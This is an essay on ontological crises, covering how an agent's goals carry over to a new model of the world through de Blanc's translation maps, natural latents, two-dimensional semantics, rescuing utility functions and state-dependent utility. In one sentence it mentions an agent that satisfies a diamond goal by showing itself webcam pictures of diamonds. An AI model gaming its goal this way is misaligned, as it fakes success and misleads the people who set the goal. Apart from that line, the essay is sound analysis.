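De Blanc translates a goal from an old ontology to a new one using only the structure of the two models. In his *finite state models*, at each time step the agent acts, the model moves into one of finitely many hidden states, and the agent receives a sensory signal. The probability of each new state depends only on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each signal depends only on the current state. So one table of probabilities for each action $x$, $T^x$, describes how the states change, and a single table, $A$, describes the signals. Tables with subscript 0 belong to the old ontology, $O_0$, and tables with subscript 1 belong to the new one, $O_1$. The possible actions and signals are the same in both, because the agent still has the same body.

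The utility function $U$ covers only the states of $O_0$. To apply it in $O_1$, the agent needs a *translation map* $\phi$ that leads back from new states to old ones. De Blanc's map is stochastic, which means that it can spread one new state over several old ones, in shares that add up to one. If $\phi(r \mid s)$ is the share of the new state $s$ that goes to the old state $r$, then $s$ has the utility

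$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r \in O_0} \phi(r \mid s)\,U(r)$$

De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states changes nothing. If the models have the same structure, the map should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. To measure how well a map does this, he adds a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as the inverse of $\phi$, though it needn't be a true inverse.) The agent can then use each model to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, it translates the new state into old terms with $\phi$, applies $T_0^x$, and translates the result back with $\psi$. The prediction should be close to $T_1^x$. The same requirement applies to simulating the old model with the new one, and to predicting the signals.

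His measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical, and infinite when the approximation gives probability zero to something that can happen. If $D$ is the divergence summed over all the states in a table, the method chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

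The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which makes the tables the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows his description in words instead.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, so the two middle cells look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

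De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still go to the right end. He also allows, as a less plausible option, that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. To see what his method recommends, he used a hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and makes small improvements until it finds no more. The search stopped at several different solutions, and he published the best of ten runs. Each row here gives the share of one new cell that $\phi$ assigns to each old cell.

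| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave utility 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others, so the five new cells get 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc expected.

The ends are easy because the agent can see them. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the second cell. The new cells then get utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent should still go to the second cell if it can, but the middle cell now has about half the utility of the second, and it is unclear what that intermediate value means.

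No evidence could raise or lower the 0.503, although it resembles a probability in that the shares add up to one and the formula for $U_1$ looks just like an expected utility. The agent knows that the corridor has five cells and may know that it is standing in the third. There is no further fact about whether this is "really" the old second cell.

Or the half could be a degree of success, so that standing in the middle is half as good as standing in the second cell. Someone who wanted to be near a window might have a goal like that. But the original goal gave no credit for near misses, since an agent in the old third cell got 0, the same as an agent at either end.

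The number comes from the way the agent moves. If $\phi$ matched the middle cell with the old second cell alone, the old model would predict that a step to the left leads to the left end. In fact it leads to the new second cell, and if $\psi$ sends the left end to the left end, the divergence is infinite. Matching the middle cell with the old third cell alone fails in the same way for a step to the right. The method therefore has to split the middle cell between the two, and an even split is natural because the corridor is the same from both ends.

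The remaining 0.003 depends only on where the search happened to stop, but it can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can either stand in the middle cell for certain or toss a fair coin that puts it in the second cell or at the left end. The middle cell is worth 0.503 and the coin 0.5, so the agent takes the middle cell. Swapping left and right throughout de Blanc's solution gives maps that minimize the quantity equally well, but the middle cell is then worth 0.496, so the agent tosses the coin.

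So the half is best understood as a weight on candidate readings, like the weight on relativistic mass. "The second cell" can be read as including the middle cell or excluding it, and the structure of the corridor favors neither reading. Averaging the two is a policy that de Blanc's method builds in for the agent.

De Blanc says that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the initial information, whether it starts from the old cells or the new ones. The old cells do return to themselves with probability 1, 0.85, 0.86 and 1, but by his own figures the middle new cell does so with probability only 0.28. Translation into the old model loses a distinction that only the new model contains.

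The method also puts both ontologies on a common scale without anyone having to choose one. Every translated utility is an average of old ones, so nothing in the new ontology can be better than the best thing in the old. Suppose the agent wants to be as far from the left wall as possible, and gives the four old cells utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The five new cells then get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The far end of the longer corridor is worth no more than the far end of the shorter one, and a step near the middle is worth about half as much as a step near the walls. Counting steps from the left wall would instead give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

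This matters if the agent is unsure how long the corridor is. Suppose it gives 55% to four cells and 45% to five, and can board one of two trolleys. One goes to the far end if the corridor has four cells, the other if it has five, and each stays at the left wall otherwise. With the translated utilities, the trolley for the short corridor is worth $0.55 \times 3 = 1.65$ and the other $0.45 \times 3 = 1.35$. If the agent counts steps instead, the trolley for the long corridor is worth $0.45 \times 4 = 1.8$, which makes it the better choice. Both calculations use ordinary expected utility, but only after the goal has been extended, and the two ways of extending it favor different trolleys.

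De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it becomes intractable for large models. A better algorithm would help with that, but it wouldn't show why resemblance between two models should determine what the agent wants.

### Variables that a new theory has to contain

Sometimes two models allow only one translation between them. Wentworth and Lorell give the conditions for this in their result about agents with different hidden variables. The two agents make the same predictions about two separate parts of the world. Each agent's hidden variable must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that it explains any connection between the parts, so someone who knew the variable would learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. A variable has *redundancy* if each part alone is enough to work out its value. A hidden variable with both properties is a *natural latent*.

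Temperature is their standard example. If two chunks of a gas at equilibrium are well separated, measuring either one gives the temperature of both. Once you know the temperature, the exact movements of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the movements in the other.

They prove that one agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever that is, if and only if its own variable is a natural latent. The other agent's variable explains the connection between the two chunks, so it must carry any information they share, including the temperature. For the converse, the other agent could use the complete state of either chunk as its hidden variable, since either one trivially explains the connection. The first agent's variable must therefore be readable from each chunk alone, which is what redundancy requires.

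In the corridor, the theorem explains why de Blanc's map was certain about the ends and split over the middle. Suppose the agent has two cameras that each report "left end", "right end" or "neither", and the four-cell and five-cell models agree on how often the cameras give each report. Either camera shows whether the agent is at the right end, and once you know which of the three reports applies, the second camera adds nothing. Any model that accounts for both cameras must therefore contain the right end, however many cells it has. Neither camera shows whether the agent is in the second cell, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a goal about the second cell will carry over.

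If a goal depends only on a natural latent, the agent doesn't have to choose a scale. It recovers the latent from the new theory's states and applies its old utility function unchanged. De Blanc's agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature has a goal of this kind. It may replace its atomic model with quantum mechanics, but it can still recover the temperature, so its doubts about physics are ordinary doubts about the facts.

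*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a reason to think that human goals could benefit from natural latents. People's values depend on variables in their own world models rather than on low-level states of the whole universe. But a variable can matter to someone without being a natural latent, and many distributions have no natural latent at all.

Interesting cases are usually approximate, and the theorem still applies to them. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. You can nearly always tell from either batch which side came up more often in the other. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, any variable that explains the similarity between the batches determines which side came up more often, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left.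 Wentworth and Lorell also hoped to cover a looser, stochastic kind of natural latent. They announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a stricter one does too, but the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

An agent also can't use natural latents to work out which variable it meant. The agent from before Joseph Black's time wanted as much heat as possible. The theorem guarantees that later physicists will still have the concept of temperature, but the agent may have meant quantity of heat.

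### Goals that already cover every theory

Structure was supposed to stand in for what the agent hadn't considered. On another view, the agent's goal already had a value for the new theory, but the agent had never worked it out. The most developed version of this view is *two-dimensional semantics*, which began as a theory of what words mean.

Two-dimensional semantics can make sense of Oscar1's position in 1750, when he was unsure whether water was H2O or XYZ although one of the two was impossible. In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers says we can consider a world as actual, supposing that things have turned out that way, or as counterfactual, holding fixed how things have in fact turned out and treating the world as a way they might have been. The word "water" can refer to different substances in the two cases.

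| | What "water" picks out in a world of H2O lakes | What "water" picks out in a world of XYZ lakes |
|---|---|---|
| If our lakes turn out to hold H2O | H2O | H2O |
| If our lakes turn out to hold XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

Kripke and Putnam's claim that "water" is rigid means that the entries within each row are the same. The *diagonal*, from top left to bottom right, gives what "water" picks out in each world if that world is the actual one.

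An agent that has to act should care about the diagonal. For Oscar1, H2O and XYZ are both hypotheses about the liquid in his own lakes, and he can say what he wants if either is true. *The Components of Content* applies the same two-part scheme to concepts and thoughts, so the scheme should also cover goals that nobody has put into words. If every goal has a diagonal, then a single utility function covers every way the world may turn out to be, and the agent's uncertainty about which of these is actual is factual. The agent may also not know parts of its own utility function, but then the missing fact is about its psychology.

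The uncontroversial case is the word "I". Someone who wakes up with amnesia and wants to be warm doesn't know who they are, but they know that warming whoever is having this thought would satisfy that wish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010), David Kaplan's rules for words like "I" are widely accepted, while David Lewis, Frank Jackson and Chalmers make a far more ambitious claim. They hold that speakers always have access, without investigating the world, to the conditions under which their own sentences are true, even if they can't define their words. On Chalmers's account, it is enough that a person who reasoned well about a full description of a scenario would judge what the word referred to in it.

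Robert Stalnaker uses the same tables but denies that speakers have this access. For him, the diagonal records what an utterance would express in each world, given how people there use the words. Chalmers gives the example of "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which is true because both words name the planet Venus. In a world where people use "Hesperus" for Mark Twain and "Phosphorus" for George Bush, it is false. This diagonal is useless as a guide to goals, because someone who wants water doesn't care what people in another world call "water". Goals extend to new theories in this way only if the ambitious claim is at least roughly right.

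### Conditional concepts

Some philosophers have proposed a concept with this structure for experiences such as pain. In *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, Majeed credits the idea to independent work by John Hawthorne and Stalnaker in 2002 and David Braddon-Mitchell in 2003. They were responding to an argument about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. Zombies seem conceivable, and many philosophers take this to show that they are possible. If they are, experience isn't physical.

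On the conditional analysis, "pain" refers to non-physical states if there are any, and otherwise to physical ones. We can imagine zombies because we can imagine that our pains are non-physical, in which case a physical duplicate of us might lack them. If everything is physical, "pain" refers to a physical state, and no physical duplicate of someone in pain could lack it.

If someone wanted less pain and their concept of pain worked like this, they would have a goal for either outcome. But *On the Conditional Analysis of Phenomenal Concepts* (2007) argues that the evidence for the analysis doesn't support it and that the main argument for it is self-defeating. *Circularity in the conditional analysis of phenomenal concepts* (2013) agrees with earlier critics that the analysis fails to capture what people find conceivable about zombies. Majeed defends the analysis, partly by distinguishing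 two ways of using it against the zombie argument.

These critics dispute a claim about the concept people already have. Even if they are right, anyone can adopt a conditional goal on purpose, as people do when they leave a house to a daughter if she is alive and otherwise to her children. But an agent that adds the condition after hearing of the new theory has not discovered what it wanted before. Its uncertainty was factual all along only if its goal already included the condition.

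Here too, the word "otherwise" covers every theory on which there are no non-physical states, including theories that nobody has thought of. But it leaves open which physical states count as pain, and that question is as hard as the one about diamond and carbon-14.

### Strengths as well as rankings

A conditional goal can be perfectly clear and still not tell an agent what to do. Suppose a believer wants to please God if there is one, and otherwise wants to help people. She gives God's existence a probability of 0.3 and has an hour to spend on either prayer or work at a shelter. If God exists, prayer is worth 1 and the shelter 0.4, since God approves of that too. If God doesn't exist, prayer is worth 0 and the shelter some positive number $b$. Then

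$$\text{prayer: } 0.3 \qquad \text{shelter: } 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7\,b = 0.12 + 0.7\,b$$

The shelter is better if $b$ is more than about 0.26. Her goal ranks the two activities in each case, but she can't learn from it how large $b$ is.

More facts about her dispositions could give us the number. If we found that she was exactly indifferent at a credence of 0.3, we could work out that $b$ is about 0.26. She should then pray at a credence of 0.5 and go to the shelter at 0.2. One firm disposition to choose under uncertainty between the two theories would be enough to put them on a common scale.

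People probably don't have dispositions like that. The believer turned to the calculation to find out what to do at a credence of 0.3, but the calculation needs her answer to that question as an input. She can't run it without a firm answer, and if she has one, she doesn't need it. She might still have firm answers at some credences and use them to work out the rest. That seems plausible for religious doubt, which people live with for years, but very unlikely for a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

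Even dispositions about what counts can be unstable. Many of Tobia and colleagues' participants, for example, gave mixed answers about whether the liquid on Twin Earth was water. One commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* says that after he gave up the belief that the universe has meaning, he was depressed and saw no point in existing. About two weeks later he decided that he cared about things simply because he was built that way, and he reports loving life more than before. If his dispositions determined how his goals applied to a meaningless universe, we would have to decide whether to use the dispositions he had during those two weeks or the ones he had afterward.

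We could say that only his considered response counts, and that the first two weeks were a malfunction. But Dai's coin-collecting robot also has a disposition of sorts, which is to crash. We would have to separate an agent's real responses from its breakdowns, which is hard to do without already having a view about what the agent should want.

### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky accepts this in his Arbital proposal, "rescuing the utility function". The name comes from "saving the phenomena", the old rule that a new astronomical theory must still predict the sunrise. By analogy, a new theory of what things are made of should by default leave our values unchanged. Yudkowsky is recommending this, not describing how people's goals in fact extend to new theories.

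In his example about warmth and kinetic energy, he distinguishes three types of agent. A type 1 agent has muddled intuitions, knows it is confused, and wants to resolve the confusion. A type 2 agent has erased all its feelings about warmth, and neither values warmth nor wants to. A type 3 agent feels about disordered kinetic energy as people used to feel about warmth, and is as content with its values as the type 2 agent.

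Since types 2 and 3 are both consistent, a type 1 agent has what Yudkowsky calls a degree of freedom. He argues for type 3 to people who are still confused, saying that it isn't especially sensible to end up as an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere. He admits that this won't persuade a type 2 agent, but adds that a type 3 agent wouldn't be persuaded by arguments for giving warmth up either.

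He also thinks that "There is really no such thing as heat!" is a disguised value judgement. Physics shows that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe. The despairing person adds the judgement that only a basic ingredient could be worth wanting, which physics doesn't show.

On this account, the type 1 agent's doubt about physics is factual, but its doubt about what it would value under the new physics isn't, because its starting point is compatible with two different goals. A decision can settle the second doubt. Someone in 1750, for example, could have resolved to value whatever warmth turned out to consist in. From then on, their uncertainty about the nature of heat would have been factual, and they could have used plain expected utility. The resolution also provides something like a scale, because Yudkowsky wants the rescued goal to preserve familiar comparisons. A person who preferred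 a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning the physics.

To find the least disruptive way of rescuing a value, he suggests imagining that you had grown up knowing the truth and that nobody had told you to panic about it. This works well for warmth but less well for "mass". A child whose textbooks used the word for rest mass would probably come to want rest mass, but one whose textbooks taught relativistic mass might not.

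Yudkowsky expects a charge of circularity, because he uses "should" to recommend rescues and thinks "should" itself needs rescuing. He replies that one may equally call the loop self-consistent. The reply is fair, but a type 2 agent could make it too. The argument therefore has to rest on the intuitions of confused people, as he says it does, and most confused people would probably share those intuitions.

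### Caloric and chili peppers

Many scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Imagine someone who enjoyed warmth, learned this theory, and concluded that the fluid was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they could give up on warmth or look for the closest thing to caloric in the new physics, which Yudkowsky tentatively suggests is electricity. He prefers that they go back to the feeling they had before they learned the theory and rescue that. He calls this "rewind and rescue" and recommends it when someone has based an explicit belief about value on a factual mistake.

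Electricity is an odd candidate. When a hot body warms a cold one, the quantity of heat behaves much like a conserved fluid, which is why the caloric theory did so well. Someone using a method like de Blanc's, which looks for similar behavior, would probably choose quantity of heat. Someone who goes back to the feeling of warmth will more likely care how hot things are. Both have rescued the goal, but in the earlier choice between warming iron and warming water, the first person should warm the water and the second the iron.

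How far to rewind is also a choice. Arbital lists several rules for deciding which explicit moral beliefs to keep. One could keep them unless doing so involves an enormous stretch, distrust any that came from fragile reasoning, or keep only the intuitions from before all theory. Each rule is internally consistent. The strictest could discard valuable beliefs, such as the conviction that every person has rights, which owes something to the belief that God created all souls equal. But keeping explicit beliefs too readily is also risky, because people are very bad at turning their intuitions into theories, and many of the results are incoherent or evil. Choosing a rule therefore involves the same freedom that Yudkowsky found in the type 1 agent.

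He also considers someone who had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, then learns that they are two different physical things. By default, both inherit the old value, but the person may decide, on learning how different they are, that only the fire mattered. If they keep both, they need a rate of exchange between them, which they may be able to get from their earlier judgements. Someone who had always found a bowl of chili as warming as an hour by the fire can go on treating the two as equal. Their earlier judgements give them no such guide for cases the old concept never covered, such as a capsule with the same active ingredient as chili that they can't taste or feel.

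### Carrying on as before

People rarely do any of this. They usually keep their everyday model, a habit Dai calls rather clever in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* because it lets them use new physics without deciding which patterns of particles are pain, or which pattern is the self. A human can be selfish by treating the object marked "self" in their model differently from the others. A machine whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself to do the same.

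For someone who lives this way, uncertainty between physical theories is always factual. The doctor who wanted dephlogisticated air in her sickroom could ask only which gas will help her patients recover, and treat the two chemistries as competing predictions about that. Her utility function would never have to rate outcomes described in the new terms. This works for many ordinary decisions, and it is better than any of the translations above because it needs no translation. It stops working when a theory makes possible something the everyday model can't describe. One of Dai's examples is minds merged into a group with no clear boundaries.

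One commenter under the essay suggests a way to extend a goal to a new theory. The world determines a person's everyday model, and the model determines the person's value judgement, so combining the two steps gives a value for every state of the world. This would need neither a decision nor a prior disposition toward the new theory. But a world that fools the person into having the same everyday model as a good world would get the same value, which is the problem with the agent that shows its own webcam pictures of diamonds. To avoid this, we would have to restrict the first step to cases where the person's model is accurate. That returns us to the original question of whether a model of tables, pains and selves is accurate about a world of merged minds.

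Dai takes seriously the possibility that no translation is acceptable. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and so would want a principled scheme, but evolution assembled our world models haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to translate them into physics. A commenter replies that the problem has too many solutions, not too few, and that adding requirements won't rule them all out unless we insist that only one translation be possible.

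They could both be right. There may be many translations and no reason that forces us to choose one, which is the position of Yudkowsky's type 1 agent. Dai's "existential angst" then depends on a further requirement, that a goal is one's own only if it couldn't have turned out differently. The people in LaPorte's history of jade didn't require this of their word for jade, and it isn't obvious that anyone should require it of a goal.

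## When expected utility needs a common scale across theories

Suppose one agent has found a single goal that applies in both ontologies, while another has a separate goal for each. Both may have to act before they know which ontology is right. Their expected utility calculations can look exactly alike, but differ in which changes to the numbers are harmless.

The diamond maker gives credence 0.6 to $O_0$ and 0.4 to $O_1$, and it has to run one of two machines. If $O_0$ is right, machine A will make one gram more diamond than machine B. If $O_1$ is right, machine B will make one gram more than machine A. Suppose first that the agent wants grams of diamond, that this means the same thing in both ontologies, and that each gram is worth as much as the last. On average, A then makes more:

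$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2 \text{ grams}$$

In milligrams, the sum is $600 - 400 = 200$, and A is still better. Changing the unit multiplies both terms by the same factor, because both measure the same thing.

Suppose nobody could agree on how to translate the old goal, so the programmers wrote a second utility function for $O_1$ from scratch. They chose two outcomes in the new physics, gave them the values 0 and 1, and worked out the other values from their preferences among lotteries, as in the example of the three holiday cities. $U_0$ puts A one unit ahead of B, and $U_1$ puts B one unit ahead of A, so the sum is again 0.2. But the programmers could just as well have used the values 0 and 10. Every value in $U_1$ would then be ten times as large, the sum would be $0.6 - 4 = -3.4$, and the agent would run machine B, even though the preferences about outcomes in $O_1$ would be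 the same.

Let $k$ be the factor by which the programmers multiply $U_1$. The two calculations are then as follows.

| | One goal for both ontologies | A separate goal for each |
|---|---|---|
| A's advantage over B if $O_0$ is right | 1 gram | 1 unit of $U_0$ |
| A's advantage over B if $O_1$ is right | −1 gram | $-k$ units of $U_1$ |
| Expected advantage of A | 0.2 grams | $0.6 - 0.4k$ |
| Better machine | A | A if $k$ is below 1.5, B if it is above |

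The same thing happens at any credence strictly between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the agent's credence in $O_0$. Suppose A is better by $a$ units under $O_0$ and B is better by $b$ units under $O_1$. Then

$$p\,a - (1-p)\,k\,b > 0 \iff k < \frac{p\,a}{(1-p)\,b}$$

The number on the right is positive and finite, so some choices of $k$ favor A and others favor B. If the agent is 99% sure of $O_0$ and $a$ and $b$ are both 1, any $k$ above 99 favors B. More evidence for $O_0$ raises this threshold but removes it only if the agent becomes certain of $O_0$.

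The zero of each scale causes no such trouble, because the agent's choice doesn't affect which physics is right.

A third option can make the exact scale less important. Suppose A has utility 1 under $O_0$ and 0 under $O_1$, B has 0 and 1, and a third machine, C, has 0.7 under both. With $U_1$ multiplied by $k$, the expected utilities are 0.6 for A, $0.4k$ for B and $0.42 + 0.28k$ for C. The agent should run A if $k$ is below about 0.64, C if $k$ is between 0.64 and 3.5, and B if $k$ is above 3.5. An agent that knew only that $k$ was between 1 and 3 would know enough to choose C.

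### What choices reveal

It might seem that we could find out which calculation an agent uses by watching what it does. But its choices depend only on each credence multiplied by the size of the corresponding unit. These three agents have different credences and different scales:

| Agent | Credence in $O_0$ | Credence in $O_1$ | Factor $k$ on $U_1$ | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
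| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/6 | 3 to 2 |

No choice between actions would distinguish the three agents. They all run machine A, and they are all indifferent between gaining two units if $O_0$ is right and gaining three if $O_1$ is right. Yet Agent 1 could be the one with a single goal measured in grams, and Agent 3 could be nearly convinced of the new physics but care little about what happens in it.

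New evidence doesn't help either. Suppose the agents see an experimental result that is three times as likely under $O_1$ as under $O_0$. Each agent triples its odds on $O_1$, so the ratio of the weights goes from 3:2 to 1:2 for all of them, and they all switch to machine B. Someone who could read an agent's program might do better, if the program stored one number that changed with the evidence and another that didn't.

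Economists and statisticians study this problem under the name *state-dependent utility*, where the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Savage showed how to infer a person's credences and utilities from their preferences, but his method assumed that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) gives the example of someone choosing between hiking and staying in to read. If the outcomes are simply "hiking" and "reading", their value depends on the weather, which violates Savage's assumption. If the outcomes are "hiking in the rain" and so on, their value is constant, but Savage's method then requires the person's preferences about hiking in the rain when it is sunny.

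Both difficulties also apply to the diamond maker. "A gram of diamond" may be worth more in one ontology than in the other. "A gram of diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms" may have a constant value, but Savage's method would require the agent to have preferences about finding such a diamond in a world where carbon atoms aren't fundamental.

Suppose we allow the utility of outcome $x$ to depend on the state $s$, and write it $u(s,x)$. If $p$ gives the person's credences, and $q$ is any other set of credences that is positive wherever $p$ is, then

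$$p(s)\,u(s,x) = q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right]$$

The part in square brackets is a state-dependent utility function, so the same choices fit the credences $p$ with one utility function and the credences $q$ with another.

Suppose that next year a pound will be worth either one dollar or two, and a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 in the first case and a ticket that pays £1 in the second. If a pound has the same value to her either way, she thinks the two cases equally likely. But if a dollar has the same value to her either way, the second ticket pays twice as much as the first, so she must think the first case twice as likely. Her choices don't show which currency she treats as constant in value. In *State-dependent utilities* (2016, first published in 1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show that a puzzle Savage had noticed comes from two equivalent representations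 that treat different acts as constants.

They also prove that someone can work out a unique state-dependent utility without assuming that any prize has a constant value. This requires a new kind of hypothetical act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. We would have to ask the diamond maker to imagine that a fair coin decided which physics was true. If it would then be indifferent between one unit under $O_0$ and one under $O_1$, $k$ is 1. Since it is in fact indifferent between two units under $O_0$ and three under $O_1$, its credences must be 0.6 and 0.4. If even with the fair coin it would want three units under $O_1$ to match two under $O_0$, $k$ is 2/3 and its credences are equal.

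*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses a similar idea. It adds preferences that depend on a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and requires the person's actual preferences to be consistent with these. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) points out that this method doesn't guarantee unique credences for the person, because the choice of hypothetical distribution is arbitrary. Earlier axioms by Karni and Schmeidler do guarantee unique credences.

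Nobody can offer the agent a coin flip that determines the laws of physics, so these methods depend on what it says it would choose, and it may have no settled answer about a newly proposed physics.

The division between credence and unit still matters, although only their product affects what the agent does. Suppose Agent 3 says the new physics is 80% likely. We can compare that figure with the experimental evidence and tell the agent that it is too confident. We couldn't criticize the ratio of 3 to 2 that way, because it combines a belief about physics with a measure of how much the agent cares.

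### A proof that there are weights

Because the choice of unit can change the answer, it is unclear whether an agent with a separate goal for each theory should add utilities at all. Riedener gives an argument that it should. He writes about uncertainty over which theory of value is true, but the mathematics applies to any set of theories that each have a utility function.

The agent compares *prospects*. A prospect gives a probability $a(i,x)$ to each combination of a true theory $i$ and an outcome $x$. Riedener assumes that each theory's ranking of outcomes and lotteries over them satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing a ranking by expected utility. He assumes the same of the agent's overall ranking of prospects. There are four axioms:

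- *Transitivity*: if one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Independence*: if one prospect is better than another, it is still better after we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
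- *Continuity*: no prospect is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

He adds a *Pareto condition* to connect the theories to the overall ranking. It applies to two prospects when each theory has the same probability under both. If the prospects are equally good on every theory with nonzero probability, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of these theories and better on at least one, it is better overall.

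By the axioms, the overall ranking of prospects must follow the expected value of some function $u(i,x)$. Now consider prospects in which theory $i$ is certain to be true. The Pareto condition requires the overall ranking of these to match the ranking of theory $i$. So if $G_i$ is that theory's own utility function, $u$ can differ from it only in its unit and its zero:

$$u(i,x) = k_i\,G_i(x) + c_i \qquad \text{with } k_i > 0$$

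If the agent's credences in the theories are $p_i$, and $E_i(A)$ is the expected value of $G_i$ when the agent does $A$ and theory $i$ is true, then the overall value of $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i\,\big(k_i\,E_i(A) + c_i\big)$$

The terms with $c_i$ are the same for every action, so they don't affect the choice. The agent must therefore maximize the sum of the theories' utilities weighted by $p_i k_i$.

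This proves that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. In the example of the two machines, the overall ranking puts A ahead by 0.2 if $k = 1$ and B ahead by 0.2 if $k = 2$. The overall ranking for any positive $k$ satisfies all of Riedener's conditions.

Riedener then uses the overall ranking to define comparisons between theories. If a difference in value on one theory counts for as much in the ranking as a difference on another, the two differences are equal by definition. On this scale, all the $k_i$ become 1, and the weighted sum becomes the ordinary expected value. His argument resembles one from 1955 by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy similar axioms, and a Pareto condition holds, society must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi needed a further assumption to make the weights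 equal.

Sepielli objected that this kind of definition assumes what it should prove, namely that agents should maximize expected value across theories. Riedener replies that the axioms and the Pareto condition have already excluded every rule except a weighted sum, so the definition only settles what to call the weights. This works as a defence of his theorem, but it doesn't help an agent that has no overall ranking yet and wants to know which one to adopt, such as the believer choosing between prayer and the shelter.

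Hedden doubts that most people have intuitions about such rankings, and says he has few if any himself. Riedener is less pessimistic, and expects that most people who are unsure about the value of equality would still prefer an equal distribution of welfare to a grossly unequal one with a slightly greater total. That seems right, but judgements about such lopsided cases show only that the weight on equality isn't tiny, so at best they put limits on $k$.

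### How much the theorem excludes

The theorem excludes some rules that need no comparison between theories. One is "My Favourite Theory", on which the agent acts on the theory it thinks most likely. Suppose two machines are equally good under $O_0$, which has credence 0.6, and one of them is better under $O_1$. The rule treats them as equally good, which violates the Pareto condition. We could let $O_1$ break ties, but by Riedener's theorem the new rule must violate one of the axioms unless it is a weighted sum.

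The theorem also excludes caution about which theory is right. Suppose a cautious agent divides its credence equally between two theories and scores each option by averaging the square roots of its expected values on them. Option X has value 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, so it scores about 2.8. Option Y has value 30 on the first and 0 on the second, so it scores about 2.7. A fair coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 15.5 on the second, so it scores about 3.9. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to both X and Y, which violates independence. Some people will think this is a reason to doubt independence, since the cautious agent seems to have a sensible aim. Riedener acknowledges that such examples can count against the axiom as well as against the rule.

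The Pareto condition is more secure for theories than it is for people. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve consider a choice between giving two people 20 units of welfare each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The coin toss has an expected value of 20.5 for each person, so a Pareto condition favors it, but it is certain to produce inequality. People who care about equality may therefore reject the condition. Riedener sees no parallel for theories, and he seems to be right, since a decision can't be unfair to a theory.

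The condition depends on the agent's having one set of credences. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), an earlier paper on related problems, considers two people who each maximize expected utility. It shows that a compromise that respects all their shared preferences and also maximizes expected utility exists only under very restrictive conditions. A single agent unsure of its ontology avoids this result because it has one set of credences over the ontologies and over what would happen in each. Two advisers, each with their own physics and their own estimate of how likely the other is to be right, might not avoid it.

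Completeness is the assumption that matters most for the scale, because an agent with a complete ranking has settled exactly how the theories compare. Riedener doubts that real theories of value can always be compared so precisely, and he proves a version of the theorem without completeness. The agent then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and one prospect counts as at least as good as another only if all the functions agree, as with the two readings of "mass". If the functions correspond to all values of $k$ between 0.5 and 1.2, machine A is better than machine B. If they correspond to all values between 1 and 2, neither is better.

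### The conditions for needing a scale

An agent needs a common scale only if the theories it takes seriously disagree about which available action is best. If one machine made the most diamond under both ontologies, it would have the highest expected utility under any positive weights, so the agent could run it. Otherwise, the agent can still discard any machine that makes less diamond than some other machine under both.

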